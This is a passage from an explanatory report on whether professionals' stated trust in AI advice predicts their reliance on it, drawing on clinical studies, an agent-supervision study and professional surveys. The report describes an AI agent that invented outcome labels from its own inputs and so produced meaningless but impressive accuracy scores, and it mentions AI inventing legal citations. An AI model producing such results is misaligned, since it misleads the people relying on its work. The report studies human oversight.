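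The correlation may also be low because everyone in a typical experiment uses the same system, so their trust doesn't vary enough to show a relationship. Statisticians call this restricted range. If trust varied twice as much in the wider population as in the experiments, and the relationship were a straight line, the 0.15 would become about 0.29. Also correcting for 30% noise in the measures would raise it to about 0.40.

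The results on better and worse systems support this argument, because trust and reliance rise together when the systems differ a lot. But the argument doesn't much help an evaluator who wants to know which members of a panel will rely on one particular system. Her experts have all seen the same system too, and the correction estimates how well ratings would work on a panel whose trust varied more than theirs.

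The most promising defence is that many trust questionnaires break the principle of compatibility, because they ask about a system in general rather than about acting on particular advice. Different questionnaires may also measure different attitudes. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, found that trust scales for automation measured two distinct attitudes.

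A trust rating can also predict one kind of reliance but not another. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, a 2019 experiment by Wiczorek and Meyer, people used a system that either raised an alarm or indicated that an item could pass. Their trust after a training session predicted how often they later followed the signal to let an item pass, with a correlation of 0.31, but not how often they followed the alarms. A cardiologist's trust might likewise predict whether she accepts advice to leave a treatment unchanged but not advice to stop a drug.

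Questions that match the behaviour more closely have predicted it well in other areas. In the meta-analysis by Sheeran described earlier, the average correlation between people's intentions and their behaviour was 0.53, mostly for actions unrelated to AI. At that level, a person above the median in intention has a 68% chance of being above the median in behaviour. The correlation is likely to be lower for AI advice, because an expert may not know how she will respond to a recommendation she hasn't seen. But this is the one defence that an evaluator can act on. The evaluator can ask what the expert would do when the system disagrees with her, as the model questionnaire does, and then test the answers against her decisions in such cases.

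### How many people a test needs

Suppose an evaluator wants to test whether a panel's ratings predict its reliance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation r at the usual 5% significance level, she needs about

n = (2.8 / arctanh r)² + 3

people. For a correlation of 0.15, this is about 350. Smaller panels can reliably detect only much stronger relationships:

| People in the panel | Smallest correlation they have an 80% chance of detecting |
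|---|---|
| 20 | 0.59 |
| 50 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.28 |
| 350 | 0.15 |

Giving each expert more cases makes the measure of her reliance less noisy, but it doesn't replace recruiting more experts. If 20 cardiologists each judge 30 cases, the evaluator has 600 decisions but can still compare the trust of only 20 people.

If the true correlation is 0.15, a panel of 20 has about a 10% chance of producing a statistically significant result. A correlation has to be at least 0.44 to be significant in a panel that small, so any significant result in the right direction would make the relationship look about three times as strong as it is. If a better-matched question raised the true correlation to 0.53, 26 experts would be enough.

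## What professionals say and what they do

All the studies below recorded both what working professionals thought of AI advice and what they did with it. The largest had 265 physicians and the smallest had 20 employees of a technology company, so none had the about 350 people needed to detect a correlation of 0.15.

### Three studies from before current language models

Three of these studies came out between 2021 and 2023. Two used an older kind of AI system and the third used no AI, so they provide little evidence about current AI, but they are still informative about physicians.

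In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues showed eight chest X-rays each to 138 radiologists and to 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who have less training in reading them. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, and two of the eight suggestions were wrong. Human experts had written all the suggestions, but labels attributed them to an AI system for some participants and to an experienced radiologist for others. Participants rated the quality of each suggestion and gave their own diagnosis.

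Radiologists rated advice about half a point lower when it was labeled as coming from an AI rather than a colleague. But the label did not significantly affect how often they got the diagnosis right, and wrong advice misled them under either label. From the ratings alone, an evaluator might have expected radiologists to catch more mistakes in advice labeled as AI.

The label may still have affected their decisions, because the estimate for radiologists is compatible both with no effect and with one label doubling the odds of a correct diagnosis. Gaube and colleagues suggest that a half-point difference in ratings may be too small to change a diagnosis, or that the radiologists gave the ratings they thought were expected of them.

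The ratings reflected the quality of the advice. Radiologists rated wrong suggestions one point lower than right ones, while the other physicians rated them only 0.4 points lower. When the advice was wrong, radiologists still got the diagnosis right in about 50% of cases, compared with 38% for the other physicians. So the group that better distinguished good advice from bad in its ratings was also harder to mislead, though two groups are weak evidence of a general rule.

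Gaube and colleagues also call physicians "susceptible" if they got the diagnosis wrong both times the advice was wrong, and "critical" if they got it right both times. About 28% of radiologists fell into each category. We would expect 25% in each even if every radiologist had the same 50% chance of getting each of those cases right, so the result is weak evidence that there are two kinds of radiologist. Identifying which radiologists are gullible rather than unlucky would take far more than two wrong suggestions per person.

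In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) studied 86 intensive care doctors and the AI Clinician, a system that recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each doctor used a computer to prescribe both treatments for 16 patients. For each patient, the doctor saw either no advice, the doses other doctors had given, the AI's doses, or the AI's doses with an explanation of which measurements had mattered most.

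Afterwards, the doctors rated their likelihood of using such a system at only about 2.4 out of 5 on average, and the usefulness of the explanations at about 2.1. But the AI's advice still changed what they prescribed. When they saw it, their fluid doses differed from those of doctors without advice by an average of 90 ml an hour. That figure counts differences in either direction, so some doctors may have moved away from the AI's dose.

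The doctors had also answered four questions about their attitude to AI before they started. Attitude correlated at only about −0.08 with the distance between a doctor's dose and the AI's, for both fluids and vasopressors, so doctors with a more positive attitude prescribed very slightly closer to the AI's dose, if at all. Doctors who found the explanations useful didn't follow the explained advice more closely than other doctors did. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that self-reports may not be a valid way to assess explanations with clinical experts.

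That conclusion is fair for the questions in the study, but those questions were about attitudes to AI in general, which are a poor match for a decision about how much fluid to give one patient. The doctors also didn't write down a dose before they saw the advice, so the results don't show which doctors followed it and which would have prescribed the same amount anyway.

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues tested the AI Clinician with 24 intensive care clinicians in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023). The clinicians thought aloud while treating four patients on a screen, and had the AI's advice for three of them. The researchers picked cases where the AI's advice differed from what most clinicians had done.

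Explanations again improved opinions of the advice more than they changed decisions. On a seven-point scale, clinicians rated the advice 0.8 points more useful when it came with a chart of the measurements behind it than when it was just text. But they chose the same treatment as the AI about 42% of the time with or without an explanation, compared with 33% for clinicians who hadn't seen the AI's recommendation.

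The recordings showed why simple agreement was a poor measure of what the clinicians did:

| How the clinician used the advice | Clinicians | Decisions with advice | Decisions the advice did not influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored it | 7 | 21 | 21 |
| Negotiated, taking some parts and leaving others | 12 | 36 | 18 |
| Followed it entirely or not at all | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Always accepted at least some part | 2 | 6 | 0 |

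Half of the clinicians negotiated. One agreed in principle with a recommendation to start a vasopressor, but wanted to give fluids first and add the drug a couple of hours later if they didn't work. A researcher who checked the prescription after an hour would have counted this as rejecting the advice, while one who checked after three hours might have counted it as accepting. Our cardiologist could do something similar by stopping the blood thinner four days before surgery when the system recommends five, and a would-trust question with three options can't record that answer.

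On average, the negotiators rated the advice's usefulness 4.6 out of 7, while the other clinicians rated it 2.8. Ratings were therefore somewhat related to what clinicians did here, perhaps because they were rating a specific recommendation instead of AI in general. However, they gave the rating after making the decision, so it may reflect that decision without predicting the next one.

Eleven of the 24 also said they would want more information from the bedside. One said that if the AI disagreed, they would go into the room, raise the patient's legs and do an ultrasound before deciding how much fluid to give. This is a conditional yes that depends on a new fact about the patient and involves no reviewer. The model questionnaire would not capture this, because its "further check" only means going back through the case. An evaluator could add "a new test or examination" to the list of things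 the check covers.

### Asking doctors whether they would stop the AI

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, came closer to asking whether doctors would trust AI advice. They put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. For each of six patients, the doctor chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, saw the AI's recommended doses and chose again. The researchers had written these recommendations themselves, and no language model was involved. After the second choice, they asked whether the doctor would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

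This is a question about unreviewed reliance, asked the other way round. Four of the six recommendations were safe, and two contained extreme overdoses or underdoses. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. (The paper's abstract gives 92% for the unsafe ones, which also counts cases where the doctor asked for a senior opinion. The 29% doesn't include such requests, so the two figures aren't comparable.)

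Doctors changed their prescribed dose in 46% of cases after seeing the advice, and the weight they gave it didn't differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. So they may have moved their doses towards advice they said they would stop.

A doctor can say she wouldn't rely on AI advice without reviewing it and still be influenced by that advice, without contradicting herself. Suppose a cardiologist plans to stop a patient's blood thinner two days before surgery and an AI system recommends ten. She would never let the system carry that out, but she might start to wonder whether two days is too few and settle on three.

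In partial defence of the doctors, those who moved most towards unsafe doses also tended to ask for a senior opinion, so a colleague might have caught the problem before the patient got the drug. Requests for a second opinion rose from 40% before any advice to 57% after unsafe advice, but were at 36% after safe advice. Junior doctors asked 70% of the time and senior doctors 28%. A panellist who ticks "yes, with oversight" once for all cases can't express these differences.

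The doctors' answers were at least stable under pressure. In one unsafe case per doctor, the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind about stopping the AI. Only two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave in and let the unsafe recommendation go ahead. But the doctors had no other patients waiting and no time limit, and more of them might have given in on a crowded ward.

### Professionals working with language models

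Studies with language models also examine how closely professionals supervise AI, because an AI agent can do a whole piece of work and leave that decision to them. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, observed 20 professionals using such an agent. Five were data scientists, five designers, five product managers and five software engineers, all at one large technology company.

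Each participant had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a firm, with help from an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The data didn't record who had left. Without guidance, the agent would invent labels for who had left, using the same measurements it then used to make predictions, which produced excellent but meaningless accuracy scores. A participant supervising the agent properly could notice this.

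Before the task, participants rated their trust in AI and their comfort with delegating to it. They also placed their usual way of working on a five-level scale that ran from the agent working alone to full human involvement. Two researchers later used the recordings to place each session on the same scale.

Of the 12 participants with less expertise in data science, seven were less involved than they had said, and the other five were as involved as they had said. On average, the 12 overstated their involvement by about one level. One designer said he led his work with AI, then sent the agent only two prompts. In the first, he pasted in the whole brief and asked for a plan. In the second, he asked whether the result met the requirements. He ended up with a complete piece of work but couldn't explain how its model worked.

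The eight experts' average gap was much closer to zero (−0.12 levels), but only because their errors cancelled out. Three of them overstated their involvement and the other five understated it, although Ma and colleagues say that experts are "calibrated or underestimate" theirs. An evaluator could use such answers to estimate how much checking a group of experts will do in total, but not to work out which experts will do it.

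Participants' trust correlated at 0.68 with their confidence in the result, but had no clear relationship with how complete or valid their work was. Of the 15 participants who got as far as building a model, 11 had the circular predictions in it, and none of those 11 noticed.

These results suggest caution about promises of oversight, especially from people who don't know the subject well enough to check the work. The main weakness is that participants described their usual work, but researchers watched them do an unusual task. One expert data scientist said that in his daily work he mostly reads summaries of what the agent has done, but that he starts by hand when the data is unfamiliar. His answer could be honest and still not match what he did in the session. Some of the gaps may also come from the coding, because two researchers judged each session's level and their agreement was good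 but not perfect (weighted kappa 0.65).

Only four of the 20 participants changed their answer when asked the question again after the task. Ma and colleagues take this to mean that the experience didn't correct people's beliefs about themselves. But if participants were still describing their usual work, half an hour with an unfamiliar dataset gave them little reason to change their answers.

Professionals can also be wrong about how AI has affected their work. Ma and colleagues cite a study by Becker and colleagues in which open-source developers thought AI had made them 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower. Future use is presumably even harder to judge.

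In medicine, some studies of language models record what physicians think of the models but not whether they act on the models' advice. In *Do I Trust the AI?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 37 physicians rate and rank case analyses, including some by language models. The physicians thought more highly of models with better scores on standard medical tests, although the gain got smaller as the scores rose. They weren't using the analyses to treat patients.

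The trial in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* measured how physicians performed with AI but not how much they trusted it. It randomly assigned 92 physicians to manage fictional patients with or without GPT-4, a model that is now several generations old. Those with it scored 43.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 35.7 for those without. The trial also recorded time spent, but without a measure of trust it can't show whether physicians who trusted GPT-4 more also benefited more from it. Choudhury's study of nurses and physicians, described earlier, recorded both trust in a recommendation and acceptance of it, but only once each person had seen that recommendation.

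### Surveys of lawyers, physicians and executives

None of these studies covers law or finance. Paragon, a recruitment firm, surveyed more than 250 legal professionals in a 2026 survey. According to Legal Cheek, only one in five had high trust in AI-generated legal work, and 42% had little or none. But at least 67% had dealt with AI output, since that many had corrected or overridden it, and 62% expected their team to use AI more over the next year.

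In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of physicians had at least one use for AI in their practice, and another 9% weren't sure which uses their practice offered. A chart in the report labels the combined 81% "awareness or use", but the AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, gives it as the share of physicians using AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023. The 2023 survey didn't separate out the unsure, so the closest comparison is 38% with 72%, which is still nearly double.

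The uses themselves are more informative than the total:

| Use of AI in the practice | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

Fewer than one in five physicians reported using AI to help with diagnosis, the use on this list that most resembles advice on a high-stakes decision. A summary of research can also affect treatment, but the physician still has to work out what it means for the patient.

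The AMA asked physicians which regulations would increase their trust in AI and make them more likely to adopt it. A clear framework for liability was the most common first choice, picked by 31%. This supports the earlier argument that expected blame affects people's answers when they are asked whether they would trust AI, although the physicians were ranking a list of regulations and couldn't choose, for example, a more accurate system.

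Executives seem to be far more trusting. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports a survey of 5,002 American office workers by Charter, a workplace research and media company. Of the 503 executives, 32.8% said they trusted AI more than their own judgment, compared with 16.3% of workers who didn't manage anyone. The title mentions only executives, but the figure for ordinary managers was slightly higher, at 34.8%.

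Charter surveyed only people who already used AI at work, so it left out anyone who distrusted AI enough to avoid it. The question also compares AI with the respondent, so a "yes" could come from high trust in AI or low confidence in oneself. Executives have to answer questions about tax, software and foreign markets, and it may be sensible for them to trust AI over their own judgment on some of these. As Peck notes, the survey doesn't show whether executives follow AI advice on consequential decisions.

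### Why high use and low trust can go together

In these surveys, the questions about trust and use often concern different tasks, so lawyers and doctors who rely on AI they say they don't trust aren't necessarily being hypocritical. The lawyers reported the most automation in tasks such as sorting documents, flagging risks and summarising case law. When Paragon asked what AI should never do, 45% named final approval of contracts and 37% named litigation decisions. Even within compliance, alerts were among the most automated tasks, while 42% wanted to keep AI away from compliance and ethics judgments.

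People can have low trust in AI and still use it for the same task if checking its work is quick. Suppose a lawyer asks an AI system for 20 past cases that support her argument, and she expects it to invent two of them. Checking all 20 would take 100 minutes, at five minutes each, while finding 18 real cases by hand would take all day. She should use the system every time, without trusting it, and look up each case. If she had to send the list to the judge unchecked, she should write it herself. In the Paragon survey, 58% of respondents wouldn't feel comfortable submitting an AI-drafted document to a court or regulator, but they could still use AI for every first draft.

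The physicians in the AMA survey may be using AI to write up operations, so a high rate of use doesn't contradict a panel's "no" to unreviewed AI advice about blood thinners.

Surveys like these also can't show whether individual people act as they say they do. The published totals for lawyers, 67% and 42%, add up to 109%, so somewhere between 9% and 42% of lawyers have corrected AI output and also have little or no trust in it. We can't tell whether distrustful lawyers correct more output because they look harder, or less because they rarely use it.

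The invented panel has the same problem. Suppose that over the next three months, 70 of the 100 experts follow the system's advice without a check at least once. Only 18 had said "yes", so at least 52 of the other 82 must have done it too. The totals would be the same in a hospital where all 18 who said "yes" and 52 of the others did this, and in one where none of the 18 and 70 of the others did. In the first hospital, the answers helped predict who would rely on the system. In the second, experts who said "yes" were less likely to rely on it than the rest. To tell which hospital this is, the evaluator has to link each expert's answer to that expert's decisions.

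### Asking first and observing later

None of these studies asked experts whether they would trust a particular system and later observed the same experts using that system in their own work. Such a study may exist, but the evidence above has to stand in for it:

| Study | When people gave their opinion | What the opinion was about | What they then did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues | During each case | The advice on that case | Diagnosed patients from stored X-rays |
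| Nagendran and colleagues | Before and after the session | AI in general, the explanations and future use | Prescribed for patients on a screen |
| Sivaraman and colleagues | After each decision | The advice on that patient | Chose treatments for patients on a screen |
| Festor and colleagues | After seeing each recommendation | Whether to stop that recommendation | Prescribed in a simulated ward |
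| Ma and colleagues | Before and after the session | Usual work with AI | Completed a 30-minute task |

Participants gave their opinions of a specific recommendation at about the time they made the decision, so those opinions can't show how well an answer predicts conduct weeks later. Opinions they gave beforehand were about AI in general or about other work. No real patient could be harmed in any of the four medical studies. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* lists this as a limitation of its own experiment, since physicians who know their diagnosis won't affect anyone's treatment may rely on advice differently. With a real patient, they might be more careful, or they might have less time to consider the advice.

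A hospital about to introduce a system could fill this gap fairly cheaply. It would give its cardiologists the model questionnaire before the system goes live and store the answers under code numbers. For the next three months, the software would prompt cardiologists for their own plan before showing its advice in a random fifth of cases, because doing this every time would slow everyone down. It would also record whether anyone checked the case before the patient got instructions.

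Suppose the answers of 100 cardiologists split like the invented panel's, and each cardiologist disagrees with the system in six of the cases where they recorded a plan. The 18 who said "yes" would then provide 108 decisions, and the 61 who asked for oversight would provide 366. The margin of error on the difference between the two groups' switch rates would be at least 11 percentage points, and probably more, because decisions by the same person tend to be alike. The study could therefore detect a large difference between the groups' behavior, but not a small one.

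The cardiologists would need a credible promise that their managers won't see individual results. Otherwise they may give the answer that looks best and then act to match it while the software is recording. Even with that promise, the questionnaire could change what they do by reminding them to check the system's advice. The hospital can test for this by leaving a random group out of the questionnaire and comparing how often the two groups follow the advice without checking it.
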